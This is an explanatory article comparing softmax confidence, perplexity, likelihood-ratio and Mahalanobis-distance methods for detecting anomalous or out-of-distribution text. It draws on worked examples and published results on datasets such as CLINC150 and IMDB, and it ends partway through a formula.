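# Detecting anomalous text from a neural network's hidden representations, compared with softmax confidence and density-based methods

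## What counts as an anomaly in text, and what a detector measures

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal in a collection. In text, the collection might be a firm's email, with spam as the anomaly, or customers' questions to a bank's chatbot, with questions unrelated to banking as the anomaly. Statisticians defined "discordant observations" as early as the nineteenth century. Anomalies are rare and can be of any kind, so nobody has a full set of them to learn from. The usual approach is therefore to model the normal examples and flag whatever fits the model badly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this description to unify methods that look very different.

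With text, we also have to choose whether to model the words themselves, the output of a classifier that processes them, or the numbers that a neural network computes between the words and the output.

### From a text to a score

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions. After a few layers, "bank" therefore has a different vector in "river bank" than in "savings bank". These intermediate vectors are the network's hidden representations, also called activations or hidden states. A vector used as a fixed summary of a text is usually called an embedding.

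The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which represents every token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so its hidden representations of a nine-token sentence contain more than a million numbers. A detector normally takes one layer and pools its token vectors into a single vector. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026), a benchmark of text anomaly detectors, compares the plain average, a weighted average, and the vector at the end-of-sequence token, where the model has already processed the whole text.

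Pooling a text's token vectors into one vector can erase what made the text anomalous. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two-dimensional token vectors. Every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every anomalous text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No anomalous token is near a normal one, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no detector can separate them after averaging.

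The last step turns the vector into one number, the anomaly score, and compares it with a threshold. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) have a chatbot reject a request $x$ if its score $d(x)$ is at least $\theta$ and accept it otherwise. The steps before the comparison determine how well the scores rank texts, while the choice of $\theta$ sets how many false alarms the operator gets.

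### Improbable text and text from another source

The standard definition of an anomaly is a point $x$ with $p(x) < \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the probability density of normal data and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. Ruff and colleagues also assume that the region where $p(x)$ is high is small compared with the space of all possible inputs, which they call the concentration assumption. For example, about 95% of a bell curve's probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, although the curve never ends. Text seems to satisfy this assumption easily, since only a tiny fraction of all possible twenty-token strings could pass for a hotel review.

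Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input comes from a different source than the examples used to build the detector. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), treats anomaly detection and OOD detection as special cases of one problem. According to the survey, the practical difference is that anomaly detection treats the normal data as a single group, while OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier with several classes, which must still classify normal inputs correctly.

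The two definitions pick out different texts, although many papers use the terms interchangeably. Hofmann and colleagues, for instance, define OOD as the low-probability set. A real guest's hotel review in rhyming couplets is improbable but still ID. A bland fake review by a competitor comes from a different source but may be as probable as any honest one. If so, no threshold on $p(x)$ can separate it from honest reviews, even if $p$ is known exactly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input from a low-density region of the training distribution does not show that the distribution has shifted.

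### Odd wording and odd meaning

Suppose the normal examples are reviews by satisfied hotel guests, such as "The room was clean and the staff were friendly." Three new sentences arrive:

- *Teh rom was claen and teh staf were freindly.*
- *The bank was closed and the trains were late.*
- *The room was not clean and the staff were friendly.*

The misspelt sentence is a statistical anomaly because almost any model of normal reviews would assign it a low probability, even though it means the same as the normal example. The sentence about the bank is a semantic anomaly because it is fluent but on the wrong topic. The complaint about the room differs from the normal example by only one "not", but it is also a semantic anomaly because the normal class consists of reviews from satisfied guests.

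The misspelt sentence shares three of its nine words with the normal review, the bank sentence five of nine (*the* twice, *was*, *and*, *were*), and the complaint nine of ten. A detector based on word overlap therefore ranks the misspelt sentence, the only one of the three from a satisfied guest, as the strangest and the complaint as the most ordinary, which is backwards. The usual fix is to weight words by rarity, which makes *bank* and *trains* count for more than *the*. But it gives even more weight to *claen* and *freindly*, which are rarer still, and little weight to *not*, one of the most common words in English. Researchers often delete very common words before counting, and several widely used lists of such words include *not*. Deleting *not* makes the complaint identical to the normal review.

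Word counts also leave out word order. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, turned the headline "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" into "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining", which has identical word frequencies. They also found that averaged word vectors carry a usable signal when the anomaly is a change of topic. A new topic brings its own vocabulary, and the difference adds up over a whole article but not over a nine-word text.

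Under the definition above, every anomaly, including a semantic one, has a low $p(x)$, where $p$ is the true distribution of normal data. A complaint is very improbable under the true distribution of satisfied reviews, but not under a distribution estimated from word counts or spelling. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) states that semantic anomalies cannot be told from normal data in a statistical way, which is consistent with the definition if "statistical" refers to estimates of this second kind. Ruff and colleagues give an example from images, where a white cat can resemble a dog more than it resembles other cats, pixel by pixel. Detecting semantic anomalies therefore depends on finding a representation in which differences of meaning are large and surface differences are small.

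Distance between hidden representations only partly follows meaning, though much of their appeal for detecting anomalous text rests on the hope that it does. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about polar bear DNA with its paraphrase and its plain negation. The sentence should lie much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, but for most of the general-purpose embeddings tested, it did not. This is one example and not a benchmark, but negation is common in ordinary text.

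A related distinction is between near and far OOD. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split a text into semantic features, which bear on the label, and background features, which do not. Moving a sentiment classifier from film reviews to book reviews changes the background ("movie" becomes "book") but leaves the words of praise mostly unchanged. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant changes the semantics. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for images, uses "near OOD" for datasets where only the semantics shift, and "far OOD" for those where the domain or style also changes obviously. Text researchers tend to draw the line by dataset. Mai and colleagues, for example, count news articles given to a sentiment model as far OOD, and a class held out from the training dataset as near OOD. A detector can do very well on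 far OOD by picking up on style alone, which is one reason *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) called for benchmarks that test semantic shift more closely.

### Three families of detector

Confidence-based detectors flag an input when a classifier gives no class a high probability. Density-based detectors flag it when the text, or its vector, is improbable under a model fitted to normal data; perplexity is the usual score for text and Mahalanobis distance for vectors. One-class methods draw a boundary around the vectors of normal examples and flag whatever falls outside. (Yang and colleagues count distance-based methods as a family of their own, but the line is thin, since Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs in the same order as the density of a single bell curve fitted to the data.)

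None of these quantities directly measures whether a text comes from a different source. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates cars from trucks. It may label a dog "truck" with high confidence, because the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match something in the dog, and it was not trained to learn a feature for "animal". Distance between hidden representations also fails here if the chosen layer never encoded what makes dogs different. Low confidence often means only that a normal input is ambiguous between two normal classes. Arora and colleagues found that repetition alone raises the probability a language model assigns to a passage, so repetitive nonsense can pass as ordinary when a detector relies on probability.

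### Grading a detector

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal input. Suppose it gives two normal texts the scores 0.2 and 0.4 and two anomalies the scores 0.3 and 0.9. The anomaly has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies.

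Some real detectors perform close to chance, which is an AUROC of 50%. Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews from IMDB as normal and negative ones as anomalies, which is the "not" problem at the scale of a dataset. They tested 33 embeddings, and the AUROC for each, averaged over a range of detectors, fell between about 44% and 56%. The best embedding reached 72% on a set of single sentences from film reviews, so these methods can detect sentiment to some extent. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance on its hidden representations had an AUROC of 53.7%.

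AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the 0.9 in the example were 0.41, AUROC would still be 3/4, but an operator who wanted to catch that anomaly without false alarms would have to set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.41. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) make this their main criticism of AUROC in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. AUROC also does not reflect how rare anomalies are. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs will raise about 5,100 alarms per 100,000 inputs, only 95 of them for real anomalies.

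Many papers therefore add a figure at a fixed threshold, most often FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Unfortunately the name has two opposite meanings, depending on which group counts as "positive":

- *Anomalies positive:* set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies, then report the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. Arora and colleagues do this, under the name FAR95.
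- *Normal inputs positive:* set the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs, then report the share of anomalies that slip through. Hofmann and colleagues do this.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another's results while switching, without saying so, which group counts as positive. The switch can change which method looks better. Podolskiy and colleagues report results under both definitions for an older, convolutional network on CLINC150, a dataset of chatbot requests. With anomalies as the positive group, Mahalanobis distance scores 16.4% and softmax confidence 26.4%, where lower is better. Mahalanobis distance does worse when normal inputs are the positive group, at 27.8% against 24.4%.

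The version with normal inputs as positive is easier to use in practice, because one can set the threshold without any examples of anomalies. It also converts directly to recall, the share of anomalies the detector catches. If 27.8% of anomalies go undetected when 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm, recall is 72.2% at a 5% false positive rate. Safety monitors need a stricter limit. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) fixes the false positive rate at 1% by choosing the threshold $t$ so that $P(S(x) > t) = 0.01$ over safe, in-distribution conversations, where $S$ is the monitor's score. It then reports $P(S(x) > t)$ over the unsafe ones.

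At a fixed threshold, a detector's miss rate can vary far more across datasets than its AUROC does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an image detector built on softmax confidence, against three sets of unfamiliar images, using one threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The AUROCs were 99%, 98% and 90%, but the detector missed 4% of the anomalies in one set, 11% in another, and 51% in the set where its AUROC was 90%.

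## Softmax confidence against text likelihood on 14 pairs of datasets

Around 2020, researchers typically tested OOD detection for text by taking two datasets from different tasks, treating one as normal and the other as OOD, and reporting an AUROC for the pair. In 2021, Arora and colleagues sorted such pairs by whether the semantic or the background features differed, and ran one confidence-based and one density-based detector on 14 pairs. They used two models from 2019, a RoBERTa classifier and the language model GPT-2, both fine-tuned on the normal data and small by today's standards.

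Their formal version of that split assumes that the semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ and the background features $\phi_b(x)$ of a text $x$ are independent. It also assumes that only the background features have the same distribution in every class $y$, so $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. A semantic shift changes the distribution of $\phi_s$ between training and test data, and a background shift changes that of $\phi_b$. Real text does not split this cleanly, but they assume it does for simplicity.

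### The two scores

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax confidence is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a film review classifier receives the sentence "The 9:15 to Leeds leaves from platform 4", and its logits are 4 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the softmax confidence is 54.6/57.3, or about 95%. The sentence belongs to neither class, but the softmax probabilities for the two classes always add up to 100%.

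Softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 0 and −3 give 95%, just as 4 and 1 do. The energy score, $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, also depends on their overall size. It is about −4.05 for logits 4 and 1 but −0.05 for 0 and −3, and a higher value counts as more anomalous. This helps only somewhat, because a text whose label is uncertain need not come from a new source. Li and colleagues tested confidence, energy and two similar scores on BART, another language model of RoBERTa's generation, and all four missed most OOD texts.

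Perplexity needs no classes. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right) = p(x)^{-1/T}$$

A language model fitted to reviews by satisfied hotel guests might give the four words of "The room was clean" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, each conditional on the words before it. The product is 0.005, so the perplexity is $0.005^{-1/4} \approx 3.8$, about the same as for a choice among four equally likely words at every step. Replacing "clean" with "flooded", which has probability 0.01, raises the perplexity to 10, and replacing it with the typo "claen", which has probability 0.0001, raises it to about 32.

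High perplexity therefore indicates an anomaly. Arora and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so their "PPL" is the reciprocal of perplexity (0.1 instead of 10 for the flooded room) and is high for ordinary text. Reversing the direction of the comparison as well gives the same AUROC.

Perplexity divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens $T$ because every extra token multiplies $p(x)$ by a number below one, so raw likelihood would make almost any long text look more anomalous than a short one. But averaging also means that a short anomalous passage barely changes the perplexity of a long document or conversation.

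### Why a classifier ignores the background

A perfect classifier computes $p(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, and with the two kinds of feature independent both overall and within each class,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(\phi_s)\, p(\phi_b)} = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(\phi_s)} = p(y \mid \phi_s)$$

The background terms cancel because $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$, so such a classifier is equally confident on a film review and a book review with the same words of praise. A language model instead estimates $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, which also depends on the background features. Most words in a text are background, though, so a change in the semantic features alone may change $p(x)$ only slightly.

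Arora and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 200 dimensions and two classes, where only some coordinates carried information about the class. They changed the distribution of one of these two groups of coordinates and controlled the size of the change with an "overlap rate". Their wording on this rate is confusing, but less overlap between the shifted and original data means a stronger shift. The density-based detector did better on background shifts and the confidence-based one on semantic shifts. The density-based detector had trouble when the overlap was large.

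A two-coordinate example shows the same thing. Let the two classes be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in each direction, centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so that the first coordinate is semantic and the second is background. The log-odds between the classes are then $4x_1$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$.

- At (2, 0), the centre of a class, confidence is 99.97%.
- At (2, 5), a background shift, confidence is still 99.97%, but the density is about 270,000 times lower.
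- At (0, 0), between the classes, confidence falls to 50%. The density is only about four times lower than at the centre of a class, and plenty of normal points have a lower density than that.
- At (10, 0), far beyond both classes, confidence is higher than for practically any normal point.

So confidence catches a semantic shift only when the new inputs land between the known classes. Nothing in the derivation guarantees that they will.

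Real classifiers are not perfect, and they start from pretrained models that encode a lot of background information. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) measured how well sentence length and disturbed word order could be predicted from the network's hidden representations at several stages of fine-tuning. As classification accuracy rose, these predictions got worse, and the AUROC for background shifts fell. The cancellation in the formula thus seems to happen gradually in practice, and a classifier with little fine-tuning keeps some of its sensitivity to background.

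### Results on the 14 pairs

For the semantic shifts, Arora and colleagues trained on the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news and used the other 36 as anomalies. They also trained on four of 14 categories of Wikipedia articles and used the other ten as anomalies. For the background shifts, they paired datasets that share a task. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

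They also trained an "oracle", a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both the normal and the OOD data and so has information no real detector would have. They trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the remaining 20%. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Shift | Confidence | Perplexity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, 5 categories | 36 other categories | semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
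| Wikipedia, 4 categories | 10 other categories | semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 66.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 57.5 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 82.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 67.1 | 77.9 | 100.0 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 85.9 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | background | 61.8 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 78.7 | 94.6 | 99.8 |
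| SNLI | MNLI | background | 75.6 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 45.1 | 81.2 | 99.7 |
| RTE | MNLI | background | 55.5 | 81.4 | 97.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | background | 56.1 | 75.7 | 99.7 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 76.5 | 68.0 | 96.7 |

Softmax confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. Two pairs are little evidence about semantic shifts, so Arora and colleagues added a controlled test in which they moved HuffPost categories from the normal to the OOD side ten at a time. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose as the classifier covered fewer categories. In a matching test for background shifts, they appended encyclopedia text to the normal film sentences and internet comments to the OOD ones. Perplexity detected OOD text better as the appended text grew from 25 to 200 words.

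The exception is MNLI to RTE. This is more likely due to MNLI's range of genres than to the some semantic shift introduced by RTE having two labels instead of three, since SNLI to RTE has the same label mismatch and perplexity easily outperforms softmax confidence there. MNLI includes many kinds of writing, from fiction to government reports, so a language model fitted to it gives RTE's sentences fairly low perplexity. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so a model fitted to them gives almost any other prose high perplexity.

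A low AUROC for confidence in the background rows is not always a failure, because the classifier may still label the new texts correctly. The classifier trained on SST-2 was right on 92.0% of IMDB reviews, against 93.8% on SST-2 itself, so its confidence in them was mostly justified. The RTE classifier was more accurate on SNLI (82.0%) than on RTE (75.1%), and its confidence was higher there too, so the AUROC fell below 50%. An operator who wants correct labels would be wrong to reject these texts. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain in such cases, though a more cautious operator, for example in medicine, might still want the texts flagged.

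The oracle scores at least 96.7% on every background shift, so these shifts are easy to detect given examples of them. On HuffPost it scores only 72.0%, less than plain confidence, so its score is not an upper bound for other detectors. The HuffPost categories overlap heavily ("Wellness" and "Healthy Living" are separate labels), which limits any detector.

With larger versions of both models, the AUROC of softmax confidence on IMDB to Yelp rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, close to the 75.5% for perplexity. On the HuffPost pair, neither method's AUROC changed by more than two points.

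Some of the near-perfect perplexity scores probably reflect formatting and length more than subject or style. SST-2 consists of single lower-case sentences with spaces before the punctuation, while IMDB reviews have ordinary capitals and run to several paragraphs. Either the formatting or the length might be enough to tell them apart. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) measured how much length can contribute, using hidden representations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One score separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the messages compared were of similar length. Another score fell less, from 89.0% to 82.8%, so the effect of length depends on the score. Saghir's comparison did not include perplexity, but without a similar check, the 97.9% on SST-2 to IMDB can't be taken as a measure of sensitivity to subject or style.

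### Repetitive text and small edits

Arora and colleagues also tried the two detectors on "challenge" datasets, which other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One appends "and true is true" five times to sentences from MNLI. The oracle scored 100% at detecting these. Perplexity scored 19.6%, far worse than guessing, so by this measure the padded sentences looked more normal than the real ones.

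This happens because perplexity depends on the average $-\log p$ per token. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 30, and "and true is true" is appended repeatedly until the text is 40 tokens long. The first copy has a $-\log p$ of perhaps 4 per token. From the second copy on, the model can predict the pattern and gives each token a probability of around 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 8.5. Someone could use the same trick deliberately to get past a perplexity filter.

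Overlap between the two sentences of a pair has a similar effect. In one test the hypothesis repeats the premise with one word swapped for its opposite, which changes the meaning but leaves nearly every token predictable. Perplexity scored 4.5% on this test and confidence 55.3%. On IMDB reviews that annotators had minimally edited to reverse each review's verdict, perplexity scored 53.5%, confidence 63.7% and the oracle only 77.5%. These reviews pose the "not clean" problem again, and the oracle's score suggests that examples of the anomaly help less here than elsewhere.

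Confidence did poorly on most of the challenge data because the texts contain cues that went with a label in training, such as many shared words between premise and hypothesis, and the classifier is confident when those cues are present. Perplexity came close to perfect only on HANS, a set of sentence pairs made from templates, where it scored 98.3% against 55.0% for confidence.

### Typos, and the likelihood ratio as a remedy

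A language model's probabilities reflect spelling and grammar at least as much as meaning. After "The room was", dozens of adjectives are plausible, both favourable and unfavourable. A misspelt word is very unlikely in any context, and a tokenizer usually splits it into several rare pieces, each of which lowers the text's likelihood. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*, Todd, Voss and Hong (2020) searched transcripts of California parole hearings, which are about 150 pages long and mostly go unread. They were looking for irregular hearings, such as one where the presiding commissioner asked the prisoner whether he was "a smart ass". A plain language model mostly flagged typos and ungrammatical sentences.

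This may look inconsistent with another of the challenge tests, where a spelling error in one word of the premise left perplexity at 43.9%, no better than chance. Both can hold. One typo is easily lost in the average over a sentence pair, so most texts with a typo do not stand out, while the few texts at the very top of the list are there because of several errors close together. (A misspelling can hardly make a sentence more probable, so the score below 50% suggests that the altered sentences differed from the normal ones in some other way as well.)

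The remedy is to compare two language models, one fine-tuned on the normal data and one that knows only general English. A typo surprises both. Todd and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{general}}$$

The factor $\beta$ puts the two models' perplexities on the same scale. It is the ratio of their averages on held-out transcripts, 9.22/22.99, or 0.40. A garbled passage with perplexities of 40 and 100 then scores 0, the same as a routine one with 10 and 25. A fluent passage that does not belong in a parole hearing might have perplexities of 20 and 25 and score 10.

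Students marked 179 passages as anomalous in 315 hearings, and a parole attorney confirmed 68 of them. If a reviewer read the 50 highest-scoring chunks of each transcript, out of 105 on average, they would find 67.6% of the confirmed anomalies with the contrastive score and 57.3% with the fine-tuned model alone. Reading 50 chunks at random would find about 48%. With 20 chunks, the reviewer would find 27.9% with the contrastive score, 23.5% with the fine-tuned model and about 19% at random. The contrastive score clearly helps, but a reviewer would still miss about a third of the confirmed anomalies after reading about half of the text.

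Todd and colleagues also tried the score on 800 genuine hotel reviews and 800 that paid writers had invented. With $\beta$ tuned by hand, they reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.679, compared with 0.667 for calling every review fake. The invented reviews were written to sound like hotel reviews, so there is no reason to expect a model of hotel reviews to score them as anomalous.

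Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide instead of subtracting, and use much larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

Suppose the two models differ only on the last word of the three hotel sentences. The fine-tuned model gives "clean", "flooded" and "claen" probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001, and the base model gives them 0.05, 0.02 and 0.0001. The ratios of base to fine-tuned probability are 0.1, 2 and 1, so the "flooded" sentence now ranks as more anomalous than the one with the typo, which ranked first by perplexity.

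There is also a theoretical argument for the ratio, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best possible test between two known distributions uses the ratio of their probabilities. Nobody knows the distribution of anomalies in advance, so any likelihood-based detection requires an assumption about it. Using $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are random strings of characters. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that anomalies are ordinary human language from outside the domain, and use the base model to approximate the distribution of that language.

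With online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups as normal data and film-review sentences from SST-2 as anomalies, the plain likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100.0%. Much of that gap comes from length. The posts are far longer than the SST-2 sentences, so their raw likelihood is lower. Dividing by the number of tokens, as perplexity does, would probably have removed part of this bias. CLINC150 is a fairer test because its chatbot requests are all short. The ratio raised the AUROC there from 82.1% to 91.7%, although a detector that also used the labels of the 150 normal classes reached 98.2%.

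Zhang and colleagues report two kinds of input on which the ratio does badly. One is text that is not ordinary language, such as spam text messages whose senders misspell words on purpose to get past filters. On a set of these messages, the plain likelihood scored 96.0% and the ratio 86.6%. The ratio discards the surprise caused by misspellings, even when they are a useful clue. On the Enron emails, where the spam is closer to normal English, the likelihood scored 72.1% and the ratio 99.1%.

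The likelihood ratio also does poorly on very short text. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 21.4% on general-knowledge questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 73.9% by having the model answer each question and then scoring the answer given the question, since the model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be strange. But with a model fine-tuned on law, the same score had an AUROC of 39.2% on the same questions, while scoring the answer by itself gave 90.8%. Choosing among these scores requires examples of the anomalies, which the method was meant to work without.

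Shaheen and Mendelson's *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) repeated the ratio as a baseline with two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It was again almost perfect on 20 Newsgroups against unrelated datasets, at 99.5% to 99.9%. On AG News, with one of four news topics as normal and the other three as anomalies, it reached only 73% to 82%, and the 9-billion-parameter model did no better than the 2-billion-parameter one. Apparently, a copy of the model with some extra training on one news topic still knows the other topics well, as the base model does.

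Shaheen and Mendelson did better on AG News, at 81% to 98%, with a method that records which internal features of the network tend to follow one another from layer to layer on normal text. On CLINC150 with the smaller model, their method scored 73.9% and the ratio scored 86.6%. The method's most confident mistakes on AG News were stories such as Intel's quarterly profits, which the dataset labels as science and technology but which could reasonably pass as normal to a detector trained on business news.

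## Softmax confidence against Mahalanobis distance for requests a chatbot cannot handle

Perplexity and the likelihood ratio score the words of a text, but a density-based detector can also score the vector that a network computes from those words. Researchers ran early tests of this on text with chatbots. Around 2020, a typical chatbot had a fixed list of "intents", such as sending a text message or asking about the weather, and a classifier that assigned each request to one of them. Each intent triggered its own response, so the chatbot had to reject requests outside the list to avoid doing the wrong thing.

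In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues compared ways of rejecting requests a chatbot cannot handle without training on examples of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the known intents, then computed softmax confidence from its output and Mahalanobis distance from its hidden representations. Both scores came from the same network, so any difference in how well they detect these requests is due to the scoring method.

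### Distance in units of spread

Let $\psi(x)$ be the vector for a request $x$, and $\mu_c$ the average vector of the training requests with intent $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far, and in which directions, requests scatter around the average for their own intent. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\psi(x)-\mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\psi(x)-\mu_c)$$

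All intents share one $\Sigma$, which assumes that their distributions all have the same shape. Sharing is partly necessary because there is too little data to estimate a separate matrix for each intent. CLINC150, which has the most intents of the three datasets, has about 100 training requests for each of its 150 intents, far too few to estimate a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns.

Suppose an intent's average is at (0, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 0.04, or standard deviations of 2 and 0.2.

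- The point (2, 0) has squared distance $2^2/4 = 1$.
- The point (0, 1) has squared distance $1^2/0.04 = 25$.

The point (0, 1) is closer to the average than (2, 0) in ordinary straight-line distance, but it is five standard deviations away and (2, 0) is only one. If the data follow a bell curve, about 61% of normal points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and only about four in a million have a larger one than (0, 1).

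The distance is a density in disguise. If the vectors $v$ of intent $c$ follow a $k$-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, their log-density is

$$\log p(v \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(v-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left((2\pi)^k \det\Sigma\right)$$

The last term does not depend on $v$ or $c$, so ranking requests by distance to the nearest average is the same as ranking them by their highest density under any intent.

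The same Gaussians also show what softmax confidence leaves out. Expanding the squared distance gives a term $v^T\Sigma^{-1}v$, which doesn't depend on the intent, plus terms that are linear in $v$. When Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities, the intent-independent term cancels, leaving a standard softmax classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi go through this step in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020). This connection motivated the score that Lee and colleagues proposed for neural classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can be good without having Gaussian hidden representations.

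In the earlier example with two classes centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the cancelled term gives the background shift at (2, 5) a squared distance of 25, while confidence stays high.

### Results on three sets of requests

The CLINC150 test set has about 4,500 requests that match one of its 150 intents and 1,000 unknown requests, which match none. ROSTD has 12 intents, which can be merged into three, and its unknown requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks. SNIPS has seven intents and no unknown requests, so Podolskiy and colleagues repeatedly held out some intents at random and treated them as unknown. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs, and unknown requests are the positive class for FPR95.

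| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 99.3 | 99.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 99.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SNIPS | 95.3 | 97.6 | 25.5 | 12.3 |

Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence in every comparison. On CLINC150, catching 950 of the 1,000 unknown requests would mean wrongly rejecting about 520 known requests with softmax confidence and about 310 with Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC gap on ROSTD is only half a point because both scores are close to perfect. The SNIPS averages are unreliable because the FPR95 for softmax confidence varied by 22 points around its average of 25.5%, depending mostly on which intents were held out.

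The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of score. On CLINC150, replacing an older convolutional network with RoBERTa raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 94.1% to 97.1%, and using Mahalanobis distance instead of confidence with RoBERTa added another 1.3 points. With the convolutional network on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance scored lower than confidence, 87.1% against 93.7%. A likelihood ratio between two small language models reached 91.4% on CLINC150, about the same as a classifier that only counted words.

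Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success of the distance to the shape of RoBERTa's representations after fine-tuning. The 150 averages on CLINC150 were nearly at right angles to one another and of nearly equal length, and the requests formed tight clusters around them. Known requests therefore varied mostly along about 150 directions, in a space with many more. The distance can be written as a sum over uncorrelated directions,

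$$d(x) = \min_c \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

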